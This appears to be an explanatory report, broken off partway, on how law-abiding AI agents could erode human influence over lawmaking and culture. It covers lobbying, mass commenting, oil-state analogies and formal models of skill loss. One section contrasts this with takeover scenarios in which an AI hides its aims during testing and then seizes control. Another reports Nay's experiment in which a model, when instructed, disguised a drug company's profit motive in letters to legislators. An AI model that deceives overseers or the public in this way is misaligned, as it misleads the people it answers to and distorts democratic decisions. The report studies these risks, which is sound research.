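# How law-abiding AI could reduce human influence over lawmaking, culture and public debate

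## What does it mean to lose influence while every law is obeyed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do work that used to give people a say in how society runs, such as drafting laws, arguing cases and making films and songs. Some researchers think people could lose much of their influence over lawmaking, culture and public debate this way, even if no AI system ever broke a law. They call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work in them, without a seizure of power. Other researchers expect AI systems to become ordinary participants in a market economy and think a shared legal system is enough protection.

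An imagined company illustrates the disagreement. It has one owner and sells water filters by subscription. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, do nearly all the work. Every statement they make is true, and all the company's paperwork is in order. A regulator publishes a draft rule that would make filter companies test their products for lead every year. Within the hour, the agents file a long comment with cost tables and milder wording that the regulator could paste in. They write to each legislator on the committee that oversees the regulator about filter users in that legislator's district, and the company registers as a lobbyist and reports its spending. The agents also publish articles and videos under the company's name. When the strict rule passes anyway, they prepare a lawsuit arguing that the regulator skipped a required step,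 and a human lawyer signs it.

Some parents in a town with old lead pipes want the strict rule. They meet in the evenings and cannot afford a lawyer, so a retired chemist among them spends three weekends writing a four-page comment. Nobody has silenced them. But each page takes up the parents' free time and takes the company only a little computing, so the gap in effort widens with every further draft, hearing and appeal. The parents could use AI agents too, though how far that would close the gap is disputed.

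Parts of this story are close to real practice. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff to research a market, build a prototype and forecast revenue, and calls the case a "non-hypothetical". Kolt reasons that such agents will soon need contracts, licences and sometimes courts, for example when a data supplier takes the money and delivers nothing. For now, they need people to act for them in law, because AI agents are not legal persons and have no standing, the right to bring a case. Kolt notes, though, that websites already let them hire humans to do this. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons. They would change this with an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, and that could hold property, make contracts and go to court in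 its own name.

At the end of 2026, AI agents can do long office tasks alone. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported that the best public models complete half of the tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Early in the year, Arbel and colleagues still cited a figure of nearly five hours. Running a whole company is a newer experiment. In July, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reported that the firm Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, from pricing to finance.

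### The basic terms

Law-abiding AI means an AI system that breaks no law in force where it acts. Since an AI system is not a legal person, the definition needs a test, and one that Kolt discusses is whether the same conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it. California and New York already use similar wording for certain dangers from the most advanced models. Because the definition covers conduct and not aims, it includes an agent that obeys only to avoid fines. It also includes one told to make "maximum profit legally", an example Kolt takes from the security researcher Bruce Schneier. Schneier guessed that such a system would find legal loopholes, some too intricate for people ever to notice.

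*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit influence. Explicit influence is what people exert on purpose, as by voting, petitioning, suing, buying or boycotting. In lawmaking, the parents used it when they commented on the lead rule; in culture, a school uses it when it chooses which novels its pupils read. Implicit influence is what people have because an institution cannot run without their work, taxes, attention or consent. A government needs inspectors and police officers, who can delay carrying out an order they think is wrong. In culture, songs have lasted only when enough people liked them to keep singing them. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit influence more important, and harder to see because nobody has yet lived without it. They argue that AI weakens both kinds when it takes over people's work.

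Loss of influence also has degrees. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps with low crime and excellent public services, but decide a shrinking share of what happens. Legislators, for instance, still vote but rely on AI to tell them which bills to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider reach than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise stay lively but have little influence.

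In absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, people can no longer secure even basic needs. In lawmaking, this might mean that a government that does not need a family's taxes or labour ends its housing benefit under rules so complex that the family cannot find out which one applied, let alone contest it. In culture, it might mean media so good at overriding people's judgment that they spend their money and health on causes they do not understand. Nobody has observed either extreme, and most current evidence concerns relative disempowerment.

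Neither degree has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end human control, rates effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes the situation at one moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Even then, a parliament may keep its full powers on paper after it has stopped deciding anything. The scale doesn't measure how the remaining influence is distributed, so a high score could hide a society in which a few thousand people hold nearly all of it.

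### Where the question comes from

Some writers picture AI systems as normal economic agents that trade, own things and use the same courts as everyone else. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over harm, so that steady trade with people is more profitable than conflict. The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, compares humans in such a world with Alaskans today. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take Alaskans' property, worth roughly $1 trillion, but they refrain largely because nobody's property would be secure afterwards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize wants full automation as soon as possible, describe how wages might collapse while people live comfortably on investments and state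 payments, much as Qatar's citizens live on the labour of migrants, who make up 94 percent of the workforce. These writers mainly offer people peace and income, and give less attention to the separate question of whether people would keep a say over future laws.

The other camp replies that lawful competition can move power away from people without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies, broadcasters and ministries that each adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, while the AI does as its owners ask. Kolt applies this idea to courts and legislatures, using the term "legal disempowerment" for the way agents that use the law come to shape it, as corporations did once the law had recognised them. Arbel and colleagues answer that people will keep the power to vote, to regulate AI and to tax A-corps. Much of the disagreement is about how effective those powers will be.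 If votes still decide what governments do, companies like the filter firm are a problem for ordinary politics, which has restrained powerful companies before. If AI supplies the bills, the briefings and most of the arguments that voters hear, the power to regulate may be weaker than it looks.

### How this differs from a takeover or a coup

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI describes a faster process, in which an AI system with aims of its own hides them during testing, waits until it is strong enough and then takes control by force or deception. Such a takeover has a culprit and a date, and it involves acts that someone could in principle detect and stop. That is why much safety research tests for deception and dangerous abilities. Researchers running those tests would find nothing wrong with the filter company. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation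 80,000 Hours, likewise argues that people could lose control even if every effort to prevent scheming AI succeeded.

The profile also describes how losing influence would feel to the people involved. A bank adopts AI traders and makes money, so its rivals do the same. Some years later, a company's board overrules its AI on strategy, and the share price falls because the AI's plan was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change it. No one receives an order from a machine at any stage, and the first people to hand over control experience it as success.

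*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming, often without stating it, that AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. If the technology stalled for a long time, or a political shock halted its spread, events would no longer follow these scenarios.

A third possibility is that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Kolt suggests that a government might use agents to find and silence dissidents, or that an AI company might instruct the agents that enforce the law to overlook its own offences. In these cases people remain in control, but there are far fewer of them and they take power deliberately. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, and may eventually reduce the influence of powerful people too.

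Losing influence to other people and losing it to AI can overlap for a long time. The filter company has an owner, who gains from each successful comment and lawsuit. As long as she understands what the agents are doing and could tell them to stop, the parents are losing influence to another person. It becomes a loss to AI only when she can no longer follow the agents' work, or cannot overrule them without losing customers to a competitor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, and their output reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, the drift can start while a person is still nominally in charge of every team.

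### Production, attention and outcomes

Claims that AI is taking over some part of public life often conflate three things: AI may produce more of the material, people may heed more of what it produces, and the results may depart from what people want.

| | Draft rules | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Production share | The part of all comments that AI wrote | The part of all new songs that AI made |
| Attention share | The part of what officials read and weigh that AI wrote | The part of listening time that goes to AI songs |
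| Outcomes | How far the final rule departs from what people want | How far the music on offer departs from what people would choose |

The later sections test each of these separately, since evidence for one is weak evidence for the next. AI could write nine in ten comments on the lead rule, but the regulator's staff could sort them into a few piles of near-copies and spend the week on the chemist's four pages. Conversely, a single AI-written comment among thousands might get a decisive share of attention and supply the sentence that ends up in the rule.

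Attention also doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose the company's agents spot an arithmetical mistake in the draft and the regulator corrects it. AI has then shaped the law, but the parents are no worse off. Bad outcomes can also happen without AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of efforts to influence governments and public opinion, all of them carried out by people. To blame AI for a bad rule, one has to show that the rule would have been better without AI.

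Barnett and colleagues give reasons to expect these links to be weak. They cite research in which campaign spending has only small effects on voter support, and they argue that rich countries would not tax and redistribute so heavily if the wealthy got the laws they wanted. If spending has so little effect on laws, cheap AI lobbying may have little effect too. This inference is more reliable for elections and large welfare programmes, which millions of people watch, than for a technical rule on filter testing, which only a dozen officials may read closely.

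Human influence is easiest to measure in production and hardest to measure in outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the human and AI shares of widely consumed content, which combines production with attention. Another of their indicators is the complexity of legislation, which roughly shows whether people can still understand it. They also want to know how well democratic procedures still change results, but concede that many such systems have no outside reference point to measure against. People's preferences don't provide a fixed standard, because culture shapes them. For example, someone who grew up on AI-made music may sincerely prefer it.

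People can be satisfied without having influence. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. One way to test for influence is to ask what would have happened if people had wanted something else. The parents supported the lead rule, but if the regulator would have issued the same text had they opposed it, they had no influence over it.

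## Why would institutions serve people less if AI did their work?

The regulator in the lead-pipe story has practical reasons to listen to the parents, because its government depends on people like them for taxes, staff and consent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence, and with it much of institutions' reason to serve people. Their argument consists of six claims. Evidence could settle some of them, but others depend on definitions or on forecasts about conditions that have never existed.

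| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Institutions now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last | Empirical, once someone has defined "roughly" |
| People keep institutions in line through explicit influence, such as votes, and implicit influence, such as their work | Conceptual as a division; how much each kind contributes is an empirical question |
| When institutions need less human work, both kinds of influence weaken | Empirical, though researchers can so far test it only by analogy |
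| Where institutions already reward results that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Empirical |
| Losses of influence in one institution cause losses in others | Empirical |
| If enough institutions drift at once, people lose command of resources and perhaps the means to survive | A forecast; calling the result a catastrophe is a value judgement |

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions match people's preferences to some degree, not that they are just. Even that claim is open to dispute. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 US policy questions and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If they are right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

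Most of the argument depends on the claim that explicit influence weakens along with implicit influence. People would still have their votes, but an election changes what a government does only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, and because leaders who ignored it would face strikes, unpaid taxes and refused orders. If AI systems do those jobs and AI firms pay the taxes, such leaders have less to fear. Similarly, a boycott hurts the water-filter company while households are its main customers, but much less once other automated companies buy most of the filters.

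Doing necessary work and having influence don't always go together. Enslaved people did essential work and had almost no influence, while pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and receive a large share of public spending. Work seems to give people influence mainly when they can refuse to do it. Pensioners can vote, but their countries also depend on their children's work, so their case doesn't show how people would fare if nobody's work mattered.

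Industrialisation brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that rich countries built unemployment insurance, pensions, and public schools and health care to stave off that threat. Once production and military power no longer depended on the size of the population, elites would have a reason to undo those reforms. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and worries more about the people who own the AI than about the AI itself.

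Harmful rewards could lead institutions to serve people less even if people lost no bargaining power. A hospital that earns a fee for each operation has a reason to operate too often. Some surgeons refuse to perform unnecessary operations because they care about their patients. An AI system that schedules operations to raise revenue might not refuse, and it might find profitable cases that no manager would have spotted.

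Two earlier scenarios contain parts of this argument. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AI would make measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, much easier to pursue than goals people cannot measure, such as actual safety. Institutions would get better at improving their numbers while people gradually lost the ability to correct the institutions. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. No board can slow its company down without losing to competitors, and the companies eventually use up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to culture and the state.

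### Evidence from states that live on oil

No known state can do without its people's work, but some have long done without most of their taxes. Political scientists call a state that lives on oil or similar income, rather than on taxing its citizens, a rentier state. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) describe how oil income may protect a ruler. The government uses the income to keep taxes low and public spending high, which dampens demands for democracy. It also pays heavily for the loyalty of the armed forces, who silence the remaining critics.

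There is fairly strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reached this conclusion after reviewing hundreds of studies. One analysis in the review pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully transitioned to democracy.

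Andersen and colleagues followed 36 countries where oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores moved in line with those of other oil producers. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic, and after 15 years their scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests and electoral competition increased. Violent repression declined only later. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. But the order of events is what one would expect if governments are more attentive to citizens whose money they need.

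The main sceptics are Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They tested this with long historical records and concluded, in the energy scholar Michael Levi's summary, that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ross finds that the effect emerged only after the 1970s, when most oil-exporting countries had nationalised their industries and taken over profits that used to go to foreign companies. A very long record includes many years when countries produced oil but their governments received little of the money. In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), Prichard, Salardi and Segal likewise found that the effect is driven by changes in government revenue, not in resource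 income as such.

The evidence on existing democracies is mixed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark produce a lot of oil and are stable democracies. It also cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who showed that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll examined Guyana after its huge oil discovery and found that oil had not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. Of the studies Ross reviewed, some found that oil makes democracies more stable, some found no such effect, and others found that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and saw signs of a resource curse when they did not allow for earlier institutions that promote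 democracy, so institutions may explain some of what looks like an effect of oil.

So oil income helps rulers who are already unaccountable, but it hasn't reliably taken power from citizens who had it. Writers on AI sometimes overlook this difference. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the units of text that AI models process, uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of what happens when a state no longer needs its people. It says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are high and citizens are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

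### Would a state that taxed AI firms behave like an oil state?

No state yet depends on taxes from AI for its revenue. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes mostly proposals in the United States, although Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the country's first tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Money from AI may also be harder to collect than oil money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which AI does most of the work and finds that ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of the lasting surplus. A levy on AI revenue or a tax on profits leaving the country works better, and the location of the servers barely matters. Without such new taxes, a government would lose income as wages fell, whereas an oil boom raises government income. If Prichard and colleagues are right that government revenue matters most, the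 government of a country with a very productive AI industry could still depend on its citizens, and a well-designed AI tax would end that dependence.

AI also differs from oil in who owns it. Many oil states own their wells, but few governments could own the leading AI companies, and most would be taxing foreign ones. Carvalho imagines AI companies withdrawing their services from a country, as workers do when they strike. A government that relied on these companies would need its citizens less, but it would have to keep the companies happy. The oil analogy leaves out this dependence on the companies, which could make things worse for citizens if the companies wanted different laws than citizens did.

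The analogy with oil states may understate the risk in two other ways. Rulers of oil states still need soldiers and police, and have to pay for their loyalty, whereas AI might eventually do much of that work. Oil also runs out or loses value, and the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic when it did. Income from AI need not decline like this, so a government might never need its citizens' taxes again.

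Norway is the most encouraging example. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund, which plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its voters could insist on a share of the profits. A proposed US law would start a similar fund with a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. *Position* argues for passing AI taxes early, before governments lose their reasons to help people. Norway's example supports that advice and suggests also protecting voters' control over the money.

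### Why the economy, culture and state may not check one another

People who lose influence in one area can often regain it through another. Workers whose wages fall may vote for a party that taxes their employers, and journalists may expose a government that ignores its voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such checks will hold, because influence in one area can be used in another for any aim, including against people's interests. A state can tax AI companies to support people without jobs, but the companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax and on media that make it unpopular. If they succeed, they have more money to spend on the next campaign.

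All three systems also have the same incentive to automate. Companies and broadcasters that keep their human staff may lose out to cheaper rivals, and a state that insists on slow human decisions may fall behind others in growth or military strength. People would then lose influence in all three systems at about the same time, and would have no strong position left from which to recover it.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows mathematically how AI could lead companies to serve people less. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but that loss is spread over all the firms that sell to the public. Each firm therefore ignores most of the lost spending it causes, and together they automate more than is good even for their owners. If workers received a share of the profits, some of the lost spending would return and firms would automate less. But getting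 firms to offer such shares is a coordination problem of the same kind.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) presents another model, which links culture and the state. In it, a ruling elite needs majority approval and can pay to change what the public wants. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster, because a divided public is cheaper to win over later. If two elites alternate in power, however, each may instead try to unite the public around its own views so that its rival cannot easily win people over. This would reduce polarisation, but an elite would still be shaping what people want.

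Neither model measures how strong these effects are in practice. The pressure to automate also varies between institutions. A company that is too slow may go bankrupt within a year, but courts and parliaments rarely have competitors that can replace them. Public bodies could therefore keep people in charge of decisions for longer than companies can, if voters were willing to pay for it.

### Formal models of the decline

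Even a patient public body needs people who can still do the work. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes how this ability could disappear. Outrage over a few selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more to AI. People lose the skills they no longer practise, and then cannot contest the AI's decisions. Sahoo argues that the loss then becomes irreversible.

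Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn a similar idea into two equations. H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and K is the ability of the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people gain skill at speed α from the work they still do themselves and lose it at speed β when they delegate. A small constant, ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. The second equation describes delegation, which grows when AI is better than people (γ) and when others are already using it (δ). The system can settle with people fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with people having no skill and delegating everything.

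In simulations based on these equations, a small improvement in AI can cause a large loss of skill. Average human skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but falls to about 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, and it stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when they change the assumptions.

The model rests on less data than these figures suggest. One of its sources is a study of 19 experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel. When they then worked without it, their detection rate was 21 percent lower than before they had used it. The model reproduces this result, and similar ones for students, pilots and drivers who use satellite navigation, but only because Park and colleagues chose a forgetting speed to match each one. They concede that such a fit has no degrees of freedom, so it could not have failed.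 A broader test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those schools over the same two decades. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.86 in the model, which is above the threshold, so either such scores are a poor measure of K or the collapse takes many years to arrive.

Park and colleagues also argue that skill could hardly recover even if people stopped using AI altogether, estimating that recovery would take about 100/α. But by their own first equation, if delegation (D) drops to zero and stays there, skill rises from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α, roughly twenty times sooner. In this model, people stay unskilled mainly because they keep delegating, since AI remains better than they are and everyone else uses it. The ability to stop delegating is therefore more important than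 the paper suggests.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model who can decide in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND. They use the idea of a decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree. On a five-member commission that decides by majority, any three members form such a coalition, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people.

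People can lose agency in this model if fewer of them take part, if AI systems gain votes, or if AI controls which options reach the people who vote. The last could happen on a commission with five human members and no AI seats if AI wrote every draft they considered. In the model's end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how large it is. The model can be used to describe lost influence precisely, but not to predict how likely the end state is.

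### What could interrupt the decline?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, challenges the mechanism that connects these steps. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the decline worse, and leave out the ways people fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Countries also differ. The European Union's labour protections might soften the loss of jobs, while China's Communist Party can control how AI spreads. Jedlička expects many branching paths, and thinks that fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives, which is the "social singularity" of the title.

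The objection also applies to Park and colleagues' equations, in which other people's use of AI can only encourage delegation. A backlash would make δ negative. If it were strong enough to outweigh the advantage of using AI (δ < −γK), complete dependence would no longer be stable and people would start to take work back. Whether a real backlash could be that strong is an empirical question, but the near-permanent trap in the model depends on assuming that it couldn't.

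Jedlička's examples also show that resistance depends on leverage. The writers could strike because the studios needed their scripts. The machine-breakers had less success, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. A backlash is therefore more likely to work while employers and governments still need people than after they have automated most of the work. Jedlička is right that a smooth, worldwide decline is unlikely, but the critique does not refute the claim that people lose bargaining power when others no longer need their work. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

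The argument's final step, that people who lose influence could also lose the means to survive, has the least support. Automated companies might outbid people for land and energy, as in Critch's scenario. But for people to go hungry in such a productive economy, their wages, investments and public payments would all have to fail, and governments would have to let it happen. The Gulf oil states aren't a precedent for this, since they pay their citizens well while giving them little say.

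## How can AI lobbying and mass commenting change rules lawfully?

Between elections, people influence rules mainly by contacting the officials who write them. Companies pay lobbyists to do this. Most lobbying campaigns involve finding the bills that affect the client, drafting changes, estimating who would gain or lose, choosing which officials to approach, and gathering supporters who will speak up. AI can now do part of each of these tasks. Much of this work is legal, since people have a right to petition their government and the law mostly requires lobbyists to disclose what they do.

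### Finding bills and drafting changes

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), John Nay of Stanford tested whether a language model could identify bills relevant to a company. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill could affect the company. The model answered correctly in 75.1 percent of 485 cases. Because most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, always answering "no" would have been right 70.9 percent of the time, only about 20 fewer cases. But text-davinci-002, a leading model until two months earlier, scored 52.2 percent, and Nay expected the improvement to continue.

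Nay's experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tests for AI models, adopted its task, and lobbyists now use AI tools in their daily work. In *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (FiscalNote, 2026), a survey of 181 people in lobbying and related jobs, 54 percent used AI to analyse or summarise bills, up from 30 percent a year earlier, and 33 percent used it to work out what a new law would do, up from 18 percent. FiscalNote sells software for this work and the sample is small, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

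The start-up Fed10 offers to handle nearly the whole lobbying process. According to the company profile *Fed10* (YesPress, 2026), its AI agents read every bill in Congress and the 50 state legislatures, flag those that threaten a client, draft an amendment and list whom to call. The founders started the company after paid consultants missed a last-minute committee change that killed a bill they supported. American legislatures introduce well over 100,000 bills in a busy year, and a committee can amend and pass one within 48 hours, so no human team can read everything in time. The profile mostly repeats Fed10's own claims, including that it caught a bill that would have cost one client $10 million a year.

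Nay's model also wrote letters to the sponsors of the bills it had flagged. One bill would have let Medicare, the US health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. Writing for the drug company Alkermes, the model supported the bill and asked for little that would help the company. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to maximise its profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes really meant to help the company. In the next letter, the model asked for Medicare to take account of the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable". This could keep the company's prices up, but the letter didn't mention profit. The model disguised the company's motive because Nay had instructed it to.

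Lobbyists can also hide a benefit in the law itself. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term microlegislation for small changes to legal text that benefit a narrow interest, often without readers noticing. In the lead rule, for instance, adding the word "new" before "filter models" would exempt every filter already on sale. McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered in 2009 while working on the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law. In some cases, lobbyists' comments went straight into amendments, and their groups' donations to senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing. McKay's finding concerns details that hardly any voter sees, so it applies even if Barnett and colleagues are right that campaign money barely changes how people vote.

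In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, on the blog Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe how AI could produce microlegislation in bulk. A language model trained on past amendments would propose a huge number of small edits and predict whether a reader would recognise each one as important. For example, if an AI summary of the amended bill left out an edit, a busy legislator might miss it too. An economic model would then estimate how much each edit would earn the client. A model of the network of legislators, lobbyists and donors would estimate what might win over a particular legislator, such as a news story, an ally's support or a donation.

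Sanders and Schneier considered the full use of such tools theoretical but plausible. Researchers are working on some parts of them. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), AI agents play the groups that a bill would affect. Each agent judges whether the bill would help or harm its group, chooses whom to persuade, sends a one-sentence argument and reconsiders its position based on the messages it receives. A lobbyist could use a simulation like this to look for allies, if the simulated groups behaved enough like the real ones.

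Two things limit how much AI can change laws by drafting amendments in bulk. A legislator still has to introduce each amendment, so a system can't get a vote on one just by writing it. Opponents can also use AI to search a bill for hidden beneficiaries, although they would have to do this before the vote, and committees often leave little time.

### Access still depends on people and money

Sanders and Schneier expect people to keep doing the parts of lobbying that depend on access and money. Canadian lobbyists similarly report in *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) that AI saves them time but can't replace strategy and relationships. If so, AI will be most useful to lobbyists who already have access, because they can now bring better proposals to their meetings with senators.

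Nay thought cheaper research and drafting could help charities and individual citizens more than large companies, which could always afford them. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a public-interest tool with a library of 3,653 documents, including versions of bills. The tool answers questions with references to the relevant passages and lets people edit a bill with AI. With a tool like this, the parents might spot the added word "new" in the lead rule, but they would still need an official willing to remove it.

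AI companies still pay people to lobby. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The client was a company or a corporate trade group in 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

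These figures cover lobbying about AI rather than lobbying by AI, but they suggest that even the companies best placed to replace human lobbyists with AI still need them. The total number of federal lobbyists grew by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2025.

Nay worried mainly that AI systems could slowly nudge laws away from what citizens want, even without planning to. This could also make AI harder to align with human values. Nay sees law as the best democratic record of those values and hopes AI systems can learn from it, but if AI helps write the law, those systems would partly be learning from their own output.

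### AI-written letters to legislators

Before language models, a campaign that wanted thousands of differently worded letters needed thousands of willing writers. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could replace them, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, which the researchers used to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

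Overall, the reply rates differed by only 2 percentage points. They were almost identical for gun control and health policy. AI letters on education got slightly more replies, but the difference could have been chance. Legislators answered AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes less often, but only by about 4 points. Some AI letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Models in 2026 rarely make such mistakes, so the gap has probably shrunk.

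A reply shows only that an office took a letter seriously enough to answer it. The experiment did not measure whether letters changed votes. Kreps and Kriner worry more that letters in general will lose their value. Officials have long treated mail as a sign of how much people care, because writing a letter takes effort. Once it takes almost none, officials have good reason to discount all letters, including those from people like the parents. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings instead. But polls cost money, and few would cover a subject as narrow as filter testing.

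### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The best-known case of suspected AI commenting concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to move households from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set manufacturers rising sales targets for heat pumps and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold. The district had spent nearly two years preparing the rules and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

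Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, although most items on its agenda get fewer than ten. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced them to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. CiviClick had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has described contacting more than half a million people in the region to get the messages.

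The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if those five people were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent, and people who had never heard of the campaign may have been more likely to reply.

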